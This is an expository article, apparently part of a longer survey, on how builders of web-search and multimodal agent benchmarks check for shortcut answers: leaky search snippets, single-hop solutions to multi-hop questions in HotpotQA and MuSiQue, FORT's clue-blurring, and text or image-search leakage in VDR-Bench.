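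A question can also pass every search check because it has no findable answer. To rule that out, Song and colleagues gave the 111 questions to people who had not seen them and let them use a browser however they liked. They answered 94 correctly (84.7%), in under five minutes on average, got 14 wrong, and gave up on three after 15 minutes. Most of the questions were therefore ordinary tasks for a person, which makes it less likely that the text-based agents failed because the questions were obscure or broken.

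Agents that can operate web pages have since narrowed the gap. As of its July 2025 update, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent led the BearCubs leaderboard with 65.8% overall and 54.5% on the questions requiring video, images or interaction, where OpenAI's earlier Operator had scored 12.7%. The filter is some evidence that this gain reflects better use of videos and interactive pages, since the builders had already removed the text routes that the agents of early 2025 could find. However, ChatGPT Agent may be able to find text routes that those agents missed.

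### Snippets and pages

A snippet check covers only the search engine's list of results, while a page check also covers the pages they link to. Suppose a search for "Ida Corrow architect" returns her dictionary entry with the snippet "English architect of public libraries and schools". The question passes a snippet check for that query, but a page check would turn up Vienna in the entry's second paragraph. A search for "Ida Corrow education" might have put Vienna in the snippet, so a question that passes a snippet check with one query may fail with another.

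Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, in effect ran a page check on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Developers of several agents had reported success rates close to 90% on it. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only wrote one Google query, opened one of the links and looked for the answer on that page. They ran it on 100 tasks sampled from across the 15 sites and, judging the results by hand, found that it succeeded on 51%.

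An agent could complete about half of WebVoyager's tasks without navigating a website through its menus, forms and filters, although people had taken high scores on the benchmark as evidence that agents were good at this. Xue and colleagues point to how the tasks were created. WebVoyager's builders started with tasks modified from an older benchmark and had a language model generate more, and many of the resulting tasks require little interaction with the site.

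The same simple agent solved 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites that Xue and colleagues built in response. It did much worse on longer tasks, solving nearly half of the easy ones (five steps or fewer for a person), 18% of the medium ones and about 3% of the hard ones (11 steps or more). A search engine can often complete a task that takes only a few steps on a website, so a benchmark with many short tasks will tend to have this problem however carefully people write the tasks.

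Xue and colleagues kept the tasks that the simple agent could solve. When they tested full agents, they started each one on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search. This keeps realistic short tasks in the benchmark, but it works only if the agents comply, so evaluators should check the traces for Google searches. A benchmark meant to test searching can't use this approach.

The results of a page check also need more interpretation than those of a snippet check. If the answer appears in a snippet, an agent can skip at least the reading and often much more, but the question's author may have intended the agent to find the answer on a page that the search returned. The human-written routes for the text-based questions in BearCubs cover 3.8 web pages on average, but some consist of a single page. Any good search for a single-page question will lead to a page with the answer,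 so a builder who rejected every such hit would have no single-page questions left. The builder has to check which steps of the intended route each hit lets the agent skip.

This makes page checks laborious. Nine searches per question, as in BrowseComp-ZH, with ten results each, would return up to 90 pages. The 480 questions that Zhou and colleagues had at that stage would return up to 43,200, many of them duplicates. A person can't read that many pages, but a language model can, and it can flag the few that seem to contain or imply the answer.

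### Google-proof questions

A fixed set of queries covers only the searches its author thought of. Some benchmark builders instead give another person the question, a search engine and a time limit, and see whether that person finds the answer.

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in 2025, combines both methods. Its question writers started from a fact and added conditions until only one answer fitted them all. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for a short-lived 1990s television series. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third had a father who spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Each clue fits many actors, so searching for any one of them returns far too many results, and there may be no page that mentions all three.

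*LakeQA* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's question writers confirmed that up to five simple searches did not directly reveal the answer and that leading models of the time failed to solve the question. Allabadi and colleagues specify ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

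Of these checks, only the five searches look for shortcuts. The other two measure difficulty. Under those two checks, a question fails if a model follows the whole intended route and answers correctly, even though nothing is wrong with the question, while one with a shortcut that takes a person 11 minutes to find passes. Difficulty and shortcuts are related in practice, since a quick answer often means a short route, but a builder who wants to know why a question failed has to look at what the solver did.

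BrowseComp-ZH provides a rare measurement of how much a second person's check adds. The question writers first ran their nine searches on each question and tried it on GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search, revising it if both models consistently found the answer with little effort. Other annotators then had ten minutes for each of the remaining 480 questions, with search engines but no language models. They found the answers to 76 questions (15.8%) that had passed the writers' checks, and the researchers removed those questions. Zhou and colleagues had expected some to get through, because people differ in search skill and in what they already know.

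One extra person will also miss some shortcuts. *LiveBrowseComp* had three people try each question for up to 30 minutes using only web search, and dropped the question if any of them answered it correctly.

The idea of a "Google-proof" question comes from GPQA, a 2024 benchmark of 448 four-option questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its builders tested the claim on highly skilled people from outside the relevant field. With unrestricted web access, they spent more than 30 minutes on average on a question and got 34% right. Experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after the builders set aside questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

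Since random choice gives 25% on four options, the non-experts did only slightly better than guessing. Suppose they found or knew the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. Then

*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) = 0.34,

which gives *s* = 0.12. On that assumption, about one question in eight was not Google-proof for these people. Non-experts who can rule out an option or two will guess better than chance, so the true share may be lower.

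Song and colleagues cite GPQA when they describe BearCubs questions as adversarial to Google Search, but BearCubs requires that the answer not appear in the search results, while GPQA requires that a capable person fail even after reading them. The web may well contain everything needed to answer a GPQA question. A chemist could read a page about a reaction and see which product must form, while a historian reading the same page would still have to guess. A GPQA question can therefore be Google-proof because the searcher doesn't understand the results, which offers little protection against a model that can work out the answer from them.

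GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, consists of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the set harder to answer by searching, but some questions will have qualified by luck. If three non-experts all guess at random, there is about an 84% chance that most of them will be wrong, even if a better search would have found the answer.

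### Checks that go out of date

The results of a search check apply only to the web and the searchers of that time. When BrowseComp was released, an early version of Deep Research had failed on its questions, and the best system its builders tested scored about 50%. *SearchArt* (2026), which compares agents on several search benchmarks, lists BrowseComp scores of 54.9% for GPT-5, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer agents may simply be better at the intended search, so their higher scores don't show that the questions have acquired shortcuts. But we can no longer infer from the original check that a capable agent can't answer the questions, with or without a shortcut.

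Human time limits have a similar weakness. In ten minutes, a person can try perhaps a dozen queries. On MERRIN, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 44 searches per question with its built-in search tool, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 39. By comparison, BrowseComp's check used five searches, BrowseComp-ZH's used nine, and the second pass by Wang and colleagues used 20. An agent that tries 40 queries has many chances to find a revealing snippet that the builder never saw, although many of its queries are repeats or dead ends and neither model did especially well on MERRIN. The natural remedy is to have a current agent do the searching, as Song and colleagues did, and to repeat the check when a better agent comes out.

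Even a thorough search check doesn't rule out questions that a model can answer from memory. The questions in BrowseComp-ZH had passed checks using nine searches, two models with web access, and a second person who had ten minutes. DeepSeek R1 could still answer nearly a quarter of them without web access when the benchmark came out. A year later, *LiveBrowseComp* reported that Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0% on the same benchmark without search, with four tries per question.

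## Whether a multi-step question needs all its steps

A question can pass both the memory test and the search check and still be answerable in fewer steps than its author planned. Researchers studied this problem in reading tests several years before it became a concern for builders of web benchmarks.

### Two paragraphs where one would do

HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, contains 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers wrote each question to require facts from two paragraphs. Researchers call each step from one fact to the next a hop, so HotpotQA is a two-hop dataset. In the standard version, a model receives the two paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs that software picked for their similarity to the question.

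One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve was established to protect. The solver is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were formerly called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, so the solver can find the former name there without learning what the reserve protects.

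Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how often multi-step questions can be answered without combining paragraphs. They trained a model that reads the question with one paragraph at a time, so it can't combine information across paragraphs. For each paragraph, the model proposes an answer and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer, then submits the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.08 F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the words of an answer match the answer key. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.76. The model still scored 52.13 when the researchers cut each question to about five words, starting from the "what" or "who".

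People could skip a step too. One group of graduate students scored 87.37 F1 on 200 questions when given all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.06 on the same questions without one of the two needed paragraphs. These were all bridge questions, in which one paragraph supplies a name that leads to the other. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, and the one-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that need both paragraphs.

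Min and colleagues then checked 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo question, where the ten paragraphs contained only one answer of the right type. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One of these asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the question can be answered without the description of him. Eight questions had needed only one paragraph from the start, and four had faulty answers. Better distractors could make the 35 require both paragraphs, but the 26 would still be answerable in one hop.

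Good distractors were hard to find. The researchers replaced the original ones with paragraphs that their own model rated most likely to contain an answer, and its score fell to 46.84. When they retrained the model on distractors of the same kind, its score rose to 60.10. About two-thirds of the fall had come from the model not having been trained on such distractors. A benchmark builder who skipped the retraining would have thought the new distractors had mostly solved the problem.

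Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar result with even less text. Their model scored every sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, where a random pick would succeed on 5.4%, and on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset. On SQuAD, where few questions need more than one hop, it reached 88.0%. One HotpotQA question asks where the hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. A solver is meant to learn first that the family runs the Oberoi Group, but the sentence with the answer, Delhi, also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so matching words is enough. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their test may overstate how many questions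 a single-hop system could solve.

Many of the shortcuts still worked among hundreds of distractors, as long as the right page was there. Min and colleagues' model scored only 38.40 when it had to work from paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia, mainly because their retrieval software, which matched words, often failed to find the needed paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.12, and when the researchers added the two needed paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.12. An agent with a good search engine is closer to that last condition.

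### Building questions from connected steps

Adding hops can make the problem worse. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a short calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds by taking all *k* steps with probability at most *pᵏ*, which falls as *k* grows. Suppose it can also answer the final step without the earlier ones, with probability *r*. This probability doesn't depend on how many steps the model skips.

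Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.9 and gets the answer right by a shortcut with probability *r* = 0.7. On a two-step question, taking both steps succeeds 81% of the time, so using the shortcut would lower the model's score. On a four-step question, taking every step succeeds only about 66% of the time, so the model scores higher if it uses the shortcut and avoids what the question was meant to test. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which *r* is lower than *p* to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of steps.

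They built such questions from simpler ones. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they give "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting a pair like this, the researchers masked the linking name in the later question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models along with the supporting paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the earlier step was unnecessary and the pair failed. A pair also failed if the models could answer its opening question without any paragraph. In symbols, with *M* for the model, *C* for the paragraphs and *q*₁, *q*₂ and *a*₁, *a*₂ for the two questions and their answers, a pair passes if

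*M*(*q*₂ with *a*₁ masked, *C*) ≠ *a*₂ and *M*(*q*₁, no paragraphs) ≠ *a*₁.

The researchers used thresholds on F1 rather than exact matches. Only 26.5% of the masked questions remained, so nearly three in four could be answered without the name that was supposed to lead to them.

The finished MuSiQue dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four steps, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that support other questions, so a model can't pick out the useful ones by their style. A one-paragraph model scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues left out the masking filter, the model scored 59.2, which suggests that the filter accounts for most of the difference. When they instead divided the questions between training and test at random, it scored 85.1, because the same single-step questions then appeared in both sets.

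Another measure, the DiRe score, tests for "disconnected reasoning". As *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) describes it, the tester makes two copies of a question and gives each copy only one of the two supporting paragraphs. If a model can still work out the answer, it did not need to connect the paragraphs. Lower scores are better, and HotpotQA scored 68.8 while MuSiQue scored 37.8.

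These scores are much lower than HotpotQA's but not close to zero. When Trivedi and colleagues applied their filter again to the finished validation questions, about a fifth of the masked questions failed. One of their models worked through the steps explicitly, and its score fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones, as the calculation predicts. An ordinary model that answered in one go scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. This would be expected if the model were skipping steps, although the longer questions may also differ in other ways.

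Researchers still use MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested models on its 2,417 development questions after leaving out 22 training questions that matched a development question or one of its steps.

However, the masking filter depends on a fixed set of paragraphs. "Who succeeded ___?" is unanswerable only because the paragraphs mention several people who succeeded somebody. On the web, a benchmark builder can't choose the distractors or remove a page that states two facts together, and new pages that do so may appear later.

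### The cheapest route to an answer

In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng and colleagues give an account of shortcuts that suits open search better, though they developed it for training data rather than for a benchmark. Their program, FORT, writes search questions, a strong agent answers them, and a smaller agent learns from the traces. The smaller agent learns little about long searches from a question that the strong agent can answer in two. Benchmark builders also need to know whether a question has a shortcut to its answer, though for a different reason.

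The account treats a question as a set of clues that the answer has to satisfy. A subset of the clues is identifying if only the correct answer satisfies every clue in it. The full set should always be identifying, but a smaller subset may be too, in which case the solver can ignore the rest.

An example is the invented question "Which town has a public library that opened between 1900 and 1914, stands on the site of a former factory, and has a clock that a ship's captain paid for?", whose answer is Tarnwick. Its author might try to make it more precise by replacing "a former factory" with "a burnt-down ropeworks". The table gives invented counts of the libraries that fit each combination of clues.

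| Clues used | Libraries that fit, with "a former factory" | Libraries that fit, with "a burnt-down ropeworks" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 640 | 640 |
| Site | 70 | 1 |
| Clock | 9 | 9 |
| Date and site | 31 | 1 |
| Date and clock | 6 | 6 |
| Site and clock | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

With the original wording, only the full set of clues identifies the answer. A solver might search for library clocks that ships' captains paid for, find an article about Tarnwick, and then confirm the date and the site on a page about the town's history. That takes at least two searches, and more if the solver checks some of the other eight libraries first. With the new wording, four subsets of the clues identify the answer, and the smallest is the ropeworks alone. A solver can therefore answer the question with one search, without using the date or the clock.

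Deng and colleagues state this as a lower bound. They imagine a solver that knows nothing about the subject and never guesses. It can use a name or number in a query only if that name or number appears in the question or in something it has already retrieved, and it answers only when its evidence confirms an identifying subset. Write *D* for the lowest average number of searches that such a solver can need when it succeeds. For an identifying subset *P*, write *Q*(*P*) for the fewest searches that confirm it. Then

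*D* ≥ min *Q*(*P*) ≥ min max{*M*(*P*), *L*(*P*)},

where both minimums are taken over all identifying subsets. *M*(*P*) is the fewest searches that could collect the evidence if the solver could type any query it liked, including names it hasn't discovered yet. *L*(*P*) is the length of the longest unavoidable chain of searches in which each needs a name or number from the one before. In words, the solver can't succeed with fewer searches than the cheapest identifying route takes, and that route can't be shorter than either its pieces of evidence or its chain of names requires.

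The bound on the right never exceeds the number of searches the shortest route takes. A real agent will usually need more searches than either figure because it has to discover the route. It may search for the clock, find nothing useful and start again. But an agent that happens on the shortest route needs only the searches on that route. If a query written from the question's own words returns a result that confirms an identifying subset, the shortest route takes one search, however long the intended chain is, because the minimum is taken over every route, including those the author didn't plan. In the Vienna question, the search for the ropeworks is one such route because it brings up the tourist page.

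Adding a clue to a question that already has a single answer can't lengthen the shortest route to that answer. Any set of clues that identified the answer before will still identify it, and the new clue may create a shorter route. To make the question harder in this sense, the question writer has to replace a clue, make one vaguer, or ask about something further along the chain.

A clue that fits only one candidate isn't always a shortcut. Tarnwick's clock might be the only library clock in the country with 61 minute marks, but if no page mentions this, the clue won't help anyone searching. The counts in the table show only how much each clue narrows the set of candidates, so the builder also has to run the searches.

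### Four risks and their repairs

Deng and colleagues identify four ways a question can be easier to answer than it looks, and FORT includes a repair for each.

The page on Tarnwick's history creates a risk of evidence co-coverage because it confirms both the date and the site. To reduce this kind of risk, FORT spreads its clues over different kinds of sources, including web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also derives facts that a single page is less likely to state. For example, if separate records show that two singers performed at the same hall, the question can say that they once performed at the same venue. FORT can also use two birth dates to calculate how many years older an academic's adviser is than the academic, or count how often a word appears in a song.

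A single clue can also be so selective that it identifies the answer by itself. For example, "won Nobel Prizes in two scientific fields" immediately identifies Marie Curie, while "worked at a university in France" barely narrows the candidates. FORT favors weaker facts like the second and combines several to identify the answer.

Exposed constants are names, phrases or numbers in the question that a solver can type into a search box. They let the solver begin in the middle of the intended chain. FORT replaces the names of people and places along the way with general terms such as "the artist" or "the institution". It also blurs the exact values that remain, so 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". The clue is still true, but it now covers 50 years, and searching for it returns nothing useful. Where possible, FORT starts from a closed loop of related things, which makes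 it easier to describe each one through the others without naming it.

Some of FORT's other disguises are closer to riddles. It may describe 17,921 as a five-digit prime number whose digits add up to 20, or September 9 as a date whose month and day are the same number. These are harder to search for, but a benchmark that used many of them would partly measure skill at number puzzles.

The remaining risk is that the solver already knows the answer. FORT starts from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page, and drops those with too little material on the web to support a question. A model may still have learned about an obscure subject from another source, so a benchmark builder also needs the closed-book test.

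The risks overlap. The ropeworks, for example, is an exposed constant and a very selective clue, and it leads to a page that covers other clues. Deng and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing one repair at a time, using 3,000 questions for each version. With all the repairs in place, an agent solved 64.2% of the questions, and the answer first appeared in round 16.1 on average. Without blurring, the agent solved 78.8%, and the answer first appeared in round 9.3 on average. Without the preference for obscure subjects, it solved 72.0% and more often named the answer before finding it. Leaving out the derived facts raised the success rate only to 67.3%, but the agent needed about 14 fewer searches per question.

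### Repairing a question after an agent has tried it

Because no repair is certain to work, FORT also tests every draft question on a strong search agent, a step Deng and colleagues call adversarial refinement. If the agent solves the question with fewer searches than a set threshold, FORT looks for the clue that made it easy and replaces it or makes it vaguer. If the agent can't solve the question at all, FORT treats it as ambiguous or too vague and makes some clues more specific.

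One draft question asked for the director of a film. The clues included the film's plot, its composer, a running time whose digits added up to 10, and an aviation incident from the year of the film's release, in which the Soviet Union shot down a target that had come from a place with four runways. The Soviet Union and the four runways were enough to identify the incident, which gave the year, and the running time then singled out the film. The solver could ignore the plot and the composer. FORT changed "the Soviet Union" to "a certain country during the Cold War", removed the number of runways, and loosened the running-time clue so that the digits only had to add up to a multiple of five.

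For drafts that had been too easy, this kind of repair raised the average number of searches from 33.9 to 82.7 and the average round in which the answer first appeared from 12.4 to 31.4.

Blurring clues too much can make a question ambiguous. If the site clue fitted 300 libraries instead of 70, for example, two or three of them might also have the right date and a captain's clock, but the answer key would accept only one town. Another FORT draft asked for a politician who belonged to an institution headquartered in "a certain European capital" and served in "a region". An unrelated person fitted all the clues. FORT restored some detail, changing the capital to that of a federal republic in Central Europe and the region to a federated state, which ruled that person out.

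Three trained annotators checked 50 drafts that no agent had solved and 50 that had been too easy, each before and after repair, without knowing which version they had. Among the unsolved drafts, the share with only one possible answer rose from 72% to 90%. Among the easy ones, it fell from 96% to 92%, and the share with unambiguous wording fell from 98% to 92%. The drop in unambiguous wording amounts to three questions, so it could be partly chance, but it is in the expected direction. Even among the questions that FORT accepted without repair, 8% were ambiguous.

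Ambiguity probably accounts for some of the difficulty that blurring adds. An agent that finds a different but valid answer is marked wrong, so the rise in success from 64.2% to 78.8% without blurring may partly reflect clearer questions rather than easier routes to the answer. Ambiguity can't explain the whole increase, because the answer also appeared earlier in successful runs without blurring.

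A few such questions are acceptable in a training set if only successful runs go into training. In a benchmark, they lower the scores of agents that did the research properly. Benchmark builders should therefore blur more cautiously than FORT does and have someone look for other answers after every change.

### Measuring when the answer appears

Deng and colleagues compare datasets using three measurements taken from the traces of successful runs. They count the agent's retrieval calls, which include every search and page request. They record the round in which the correct answer first appears, in either the retrieved text or the agent's own text. They also calculate the share of runs in which the agent names the answer before any retrieved text contains it.

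The number of calls alone can overstate how much searching a question requires. On OpenSeeker, an openly available set of training questions, successful runs averaged 50.2 calls, but the answer first appeared in round 2.5 on average. In 20.0% of runs, the agent named the answer before finding it. After the answer appeared, the agents mostly checked it or followed other leads. A round can include several calls, so the two averages aren't in the same unit, but an agent would have to make a great many calls per round to explain the difference.

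For FORT's questions, the corresponding figures in the test with 3,000 questions were 92.3 calls, round 16.1 and 12.7%. A separate comparison is fairer because one agent received 200 questions from each of several datasets, with the same search limit. InfoSeek, DeepResearch-9K and REDSearcher, like OpenSeeker, are open sets of questions for training search agents.

| Dataset | Round in which the answer first appeared | Runs naming the answer before evidence | Retrieval calls |
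|---|---|---|---|
| FORT | 46.9 | 11.0% | 141.0 |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 11.8% | 92.1 |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 31.9% | 84.7 |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 2.0% | 20.6 |
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 27.2% | 47.8 |

FORT's questions took the most calls, and their answers stayed hidden the longest. InfoSeek had by far the lowest share of runs in which the agent named the answer early, yet its questions took the fewest calls. A low share of early answers therefore doesn't show on its own that a question requires much searching. OpenSeeker's figures also differ considerably from those in the other test. The measurements apply to a dataset paired with a particular agent, so a builder can't assume they hold for a stronger agent.

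Deng and colleagues also tested whether a late answer makes for better training data. They trained models on 12,000 examples from either open datasets or FORT, with both sets averaging 140 calls per example. In the open data, the answer first appeared in round 22.3 on average, and the trained model scored 49.5% on BrowseComp. In FORT's data, the answer first appeared in round 47.0 on average, and the model scored 52.9%. Going from 40 to 140 calls within the open data had added only 2.4 points. FORT's questions also differ in other ways, so the late answer may not be the only reason for the improvement.

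A late first appearance shows that the agent didn't find a shortcut, but the question may still have one. The measurements also leave out failed runs. In one test of 2,000 FORT questions, the agent solved only 29.0%, so the averages for that test cover fewer than a third of the questions.

The answer can appear in text the agent opens before the agent is able to recognise it. If an agent opens a list of every library built before 1914, Tarnwick appears in that round, but the agent has no reason yet to choose it over hundreds of others. The software also matches the answer's text, so it makes the same errors here as in a search check.

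The share of runs that name the answer early works well as a measure of visible shortcuts. Annotators agreed that 89 of 100 runs the software had flagged were shortcuts of this kind, and they found only 3 among 100 unflagged runs. But the measure misses cases where the agent remembers the answer and doesn't write it down before finding it.

Deng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 match each clue in 200 successful FORT runs to the searches that dealt with it. For 40.2% of the clues, those searches alone narrowed the field to one or two plausible answers, even though FORT selects its clues to avoid this. The runs averaged 139.6 calls, but the most demanding chain of dependent searches averaged only 5.9 steps, so most of the searching was not part of one long chain. Some of it will have been necessary to compare candidates, but a high number of calls isn't evidence that a benchmark tests long chains.

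None of the three measurements shows which of the intended steps an agent skipped. A builder could find out by adapting MuSiQue's masking to the web, deleting one clue at a time and checking whether the agent still gives the expected answer to each shortened question. If the Tarnwick agent succeeds without the date and the clock, the site alone is enough. This test takes one extra run per clue, or several if the agent's results vary, and it can reveal an unnecessary clue even when the full question led to a long search. The builder needn't remove every unnecessary clue, because such a clue can help a solver rule out other answers. The question needs rewriting if the remaining clues lead to the answer by a shorter route than the intended one.

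## Whether text can replace the image during a search

An agent that can't answer the Tarnwick question from memory may still not need the photograph, because a search for the burnt-down ropeworks could lead it to the library. To detect this shortcut, builders run the same agent on the same questions under several conditions, changing which searches it may make or what it receives in place of the image. A blind test without tools would miss the shortcut because the model can't search, and a normal run can't rule out that the agent used the photograph.

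### What each comparison isolates

| Condition | How an agent might reach "Vienna" |
|---|---|
| Image, no search | It recognises the library and remembers the rest, or it guesses |
| Image and text search | It recognises the library and looks up the architect, or it searches for the ropeworks |
| Image and whole-image search | A page with a copy of the photograph names the library, and the agent remembers the rest |
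| Image and both searches | A copy of the photograph gives the name, and text pages give the rest |
| Caption and text search | A written description of the photograph, or the question's own wording, is enough to find the library |

The gain from adding text search measures how much the agent learns from reading the web. The agent can still look at the photograph, so this gain doesn't show that the photograph is unnecessary. The gain from whole-image search measures how often a copy of the picture leads to the answer. Comparing an agent that has both searches with one that has only text search shows what image matching adds once the agent can read web pages. Comparing results with the image to results with a caption shows what the agent gains from seeing the picture itself.

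The result of replacing an image with a caption depends on who or what wrote the caption, because captions can reveal too much or too little. The caption "Tarnwick Public Library" identifies the building, which the agent was meant to do from the image, while "a domed building" omits details a careful viewer would notice.

None of these comparisons isolates the ropeworks route. To isolate it, a builder has to combine the blind test with the text-search test by giving the agent the question and a text search engine, but neither the photograph nor a description of it. This run costs no more than the others, but builders of multimodal search benchmarks rarely report it.

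### Where a question needs an image

Some questions need an image only to identify something. In the Tarnwick question, an agent that knows which library the photograph shows can find the answer by searching text. A benchmark builder can test for this by replacing the photograph with the words "Tarnwick Public Library". If the agent does equally well, the question tests recognition followed by ordinary text search. *VisBrowse-Bench* criticises earlier benchmarks for this weakness.

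Other questions depend on details in the given image. Suppose the photograph shows four busts above the library's door, and the question asks which of the people portrayed was still alive when the library opened. Knowing the library's name is little help unless a web page lists the busts.

The agent may also have to find an image to answer a question. To work out how many columns stand at the entrance of the school where Corrow studied, it would start from a photograph of the library and finish with one of the school. *UNIBROWSE* (2026), a method for generating search questions, calls these patterns image-to-text and text-to-image, and combines them in some questions.

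*ModalSearcher* (2026) labels 100 of its 300 test questions as needing only the images supplied and 200 as needing images found during the search. The labels describe the evidence intended in the reference solution and don't rule out a solution through text, so a builder still has to test whether an agent can answer without that evidence.

*CrossModalQA* (2026) asks all its questions in words, partly so that systems can't use a supplied image as a retrieval shortcut. But the wording must then contain enough clues to start the search, and those clues may lead to a page that states the answer. *InterLV-Search* (2026) describes a thing without naming it and asks about its picture. Its builders remove questions that a solver could answer by search alone, from the picture alone, by guessing or from the picture's metadata. Wang and colleagues told MERRIN's question writers to avoid asking for anything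 a solver could learn from a caption, the text around an image or its alt-text (a written description stored in the page's code).

*WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) pairs each of 150 tasks with a hidden target image and asks the agent to identify the image that supports its answer. A correct answer with the wrong image suggests that the agent took a shortcut, although another photograph of the same subject, such as an entrance, could be equally good evidence.

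### Five benchmarks under the same conditions

The most systematic comparison comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*. They tested five existing benchmarks of questions about images, along with VDR-Bench, which they built in response to the results. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. Another model wrote the captions.

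| Benchmark | Image, no search | Image, whole-image search | Image, text search | Image, both searches | Caption, no search | Caption, text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 69.7 | 75.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| LiveVQA | 60.3 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| FVQA | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 43.1 | 42.6 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 43.9 |
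| MMSearch | 39.8 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 28.1 | 33.3 |
| VDR-Bench | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Gemini answered more than 60% of the questions on three of the older benchmarks without searching. Text search slightly lowered its score on SimpleVQA, so that benchmark mostly tests what the model recognises and remembers.

On MMSearch, text search raised Gemini's score from 39.8% to 57.3%, while whole-image search raised it only to 50.3%. Zeng and colleagues take gains like this as a sign that the questions leak their answers through text, but the test doesn't establish that, because Gemini still had the images. It may, for example, have recognised a building in an image and then searched for its architect, which is a legitimate use of the image.

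The caption runs are better evidence. Tongyi DeepResearch, a text-only search agent, answered 14.6% of the MMSearch questions from captions alone and 45.0% with captions and text search. It did better without the picture than Gemini did with the picture and no search. Wu and colleagues count 171 questions with an image among MMSearch's 300. Both percentages fit a total of 171, so text-only questions don't explain the result. A caption and text search were enough to answer at least 45% of the questions with images.

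Gemini scored only 33.3% with captions and text search, but 24 points higher when images replaced the captions. A benchmark builder who tested only Gemini would have underestimated how many questions an agent can answer from captions.

Zeng and colleagues attribute text leaks to intersecting clues in a question's wording. These clues form what Deng and colleagues call an identifying subset, so an agent can find the right entity by cross-checking text, without the image.

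Whole-image search leaks the answer when the web contains a copy or near-copy of the picture on a page that identifies its subject. The agent can then get the name without examining the picture. On FVQA, this kind of search raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, from 34.7% to 53.7%. Such a score is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a tourist's own photograph of the library, which has no copy online.

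Some questions need both searches. On MMSearch, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 18.7% without search, 36.3% with whole-image search, 40.9% with text search and 66.7% with both. Suppose that an added search never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Then the model can answer at most

18.7 + 17.6 + 22.2 = 58.5%

of the questions with no more than one kind of search, and at least 8.2% need both. In these questions, image matching probably supplies a name and text supplies the fact. They do require the image, but the agent may have done nothing with it except submit it to a search engine.

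### How VDR-Bench tries to close these routes

For VDR-Bench's 2,000 questions, Zeng and colleagues started with sharp pictures that show several things, because a search with the whole picture is then less likely to single out the right one. They built the questions in five steps:

1. Annotators cropped out an object, logo, landmark or person and ran an image search on the crop.
2. A model extracted names from the results and checked them against the crop. People then confirmed that a search with the whole picture would not easily reveal the name.
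3. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question about the named thing, and people reviewed it.
4. Software lengthened the question by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. A question about a company's logo might become one about the city where the company has its headquarters.
5. Software checked that the recorded searches and linked facts led to the answer. People then removed questions that a solver could answer from text or prior knowledge.

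The check in step 2 addresses near-duplicate images, but protection against finding the answer through text depends on the reviewers' judgement in step 5. The researchers don't report how many questions the reviewers removed. They also don't report running a text-search agent on the draft questions and deleting the ones it solved, as Song and colleagues did for BearCubs.

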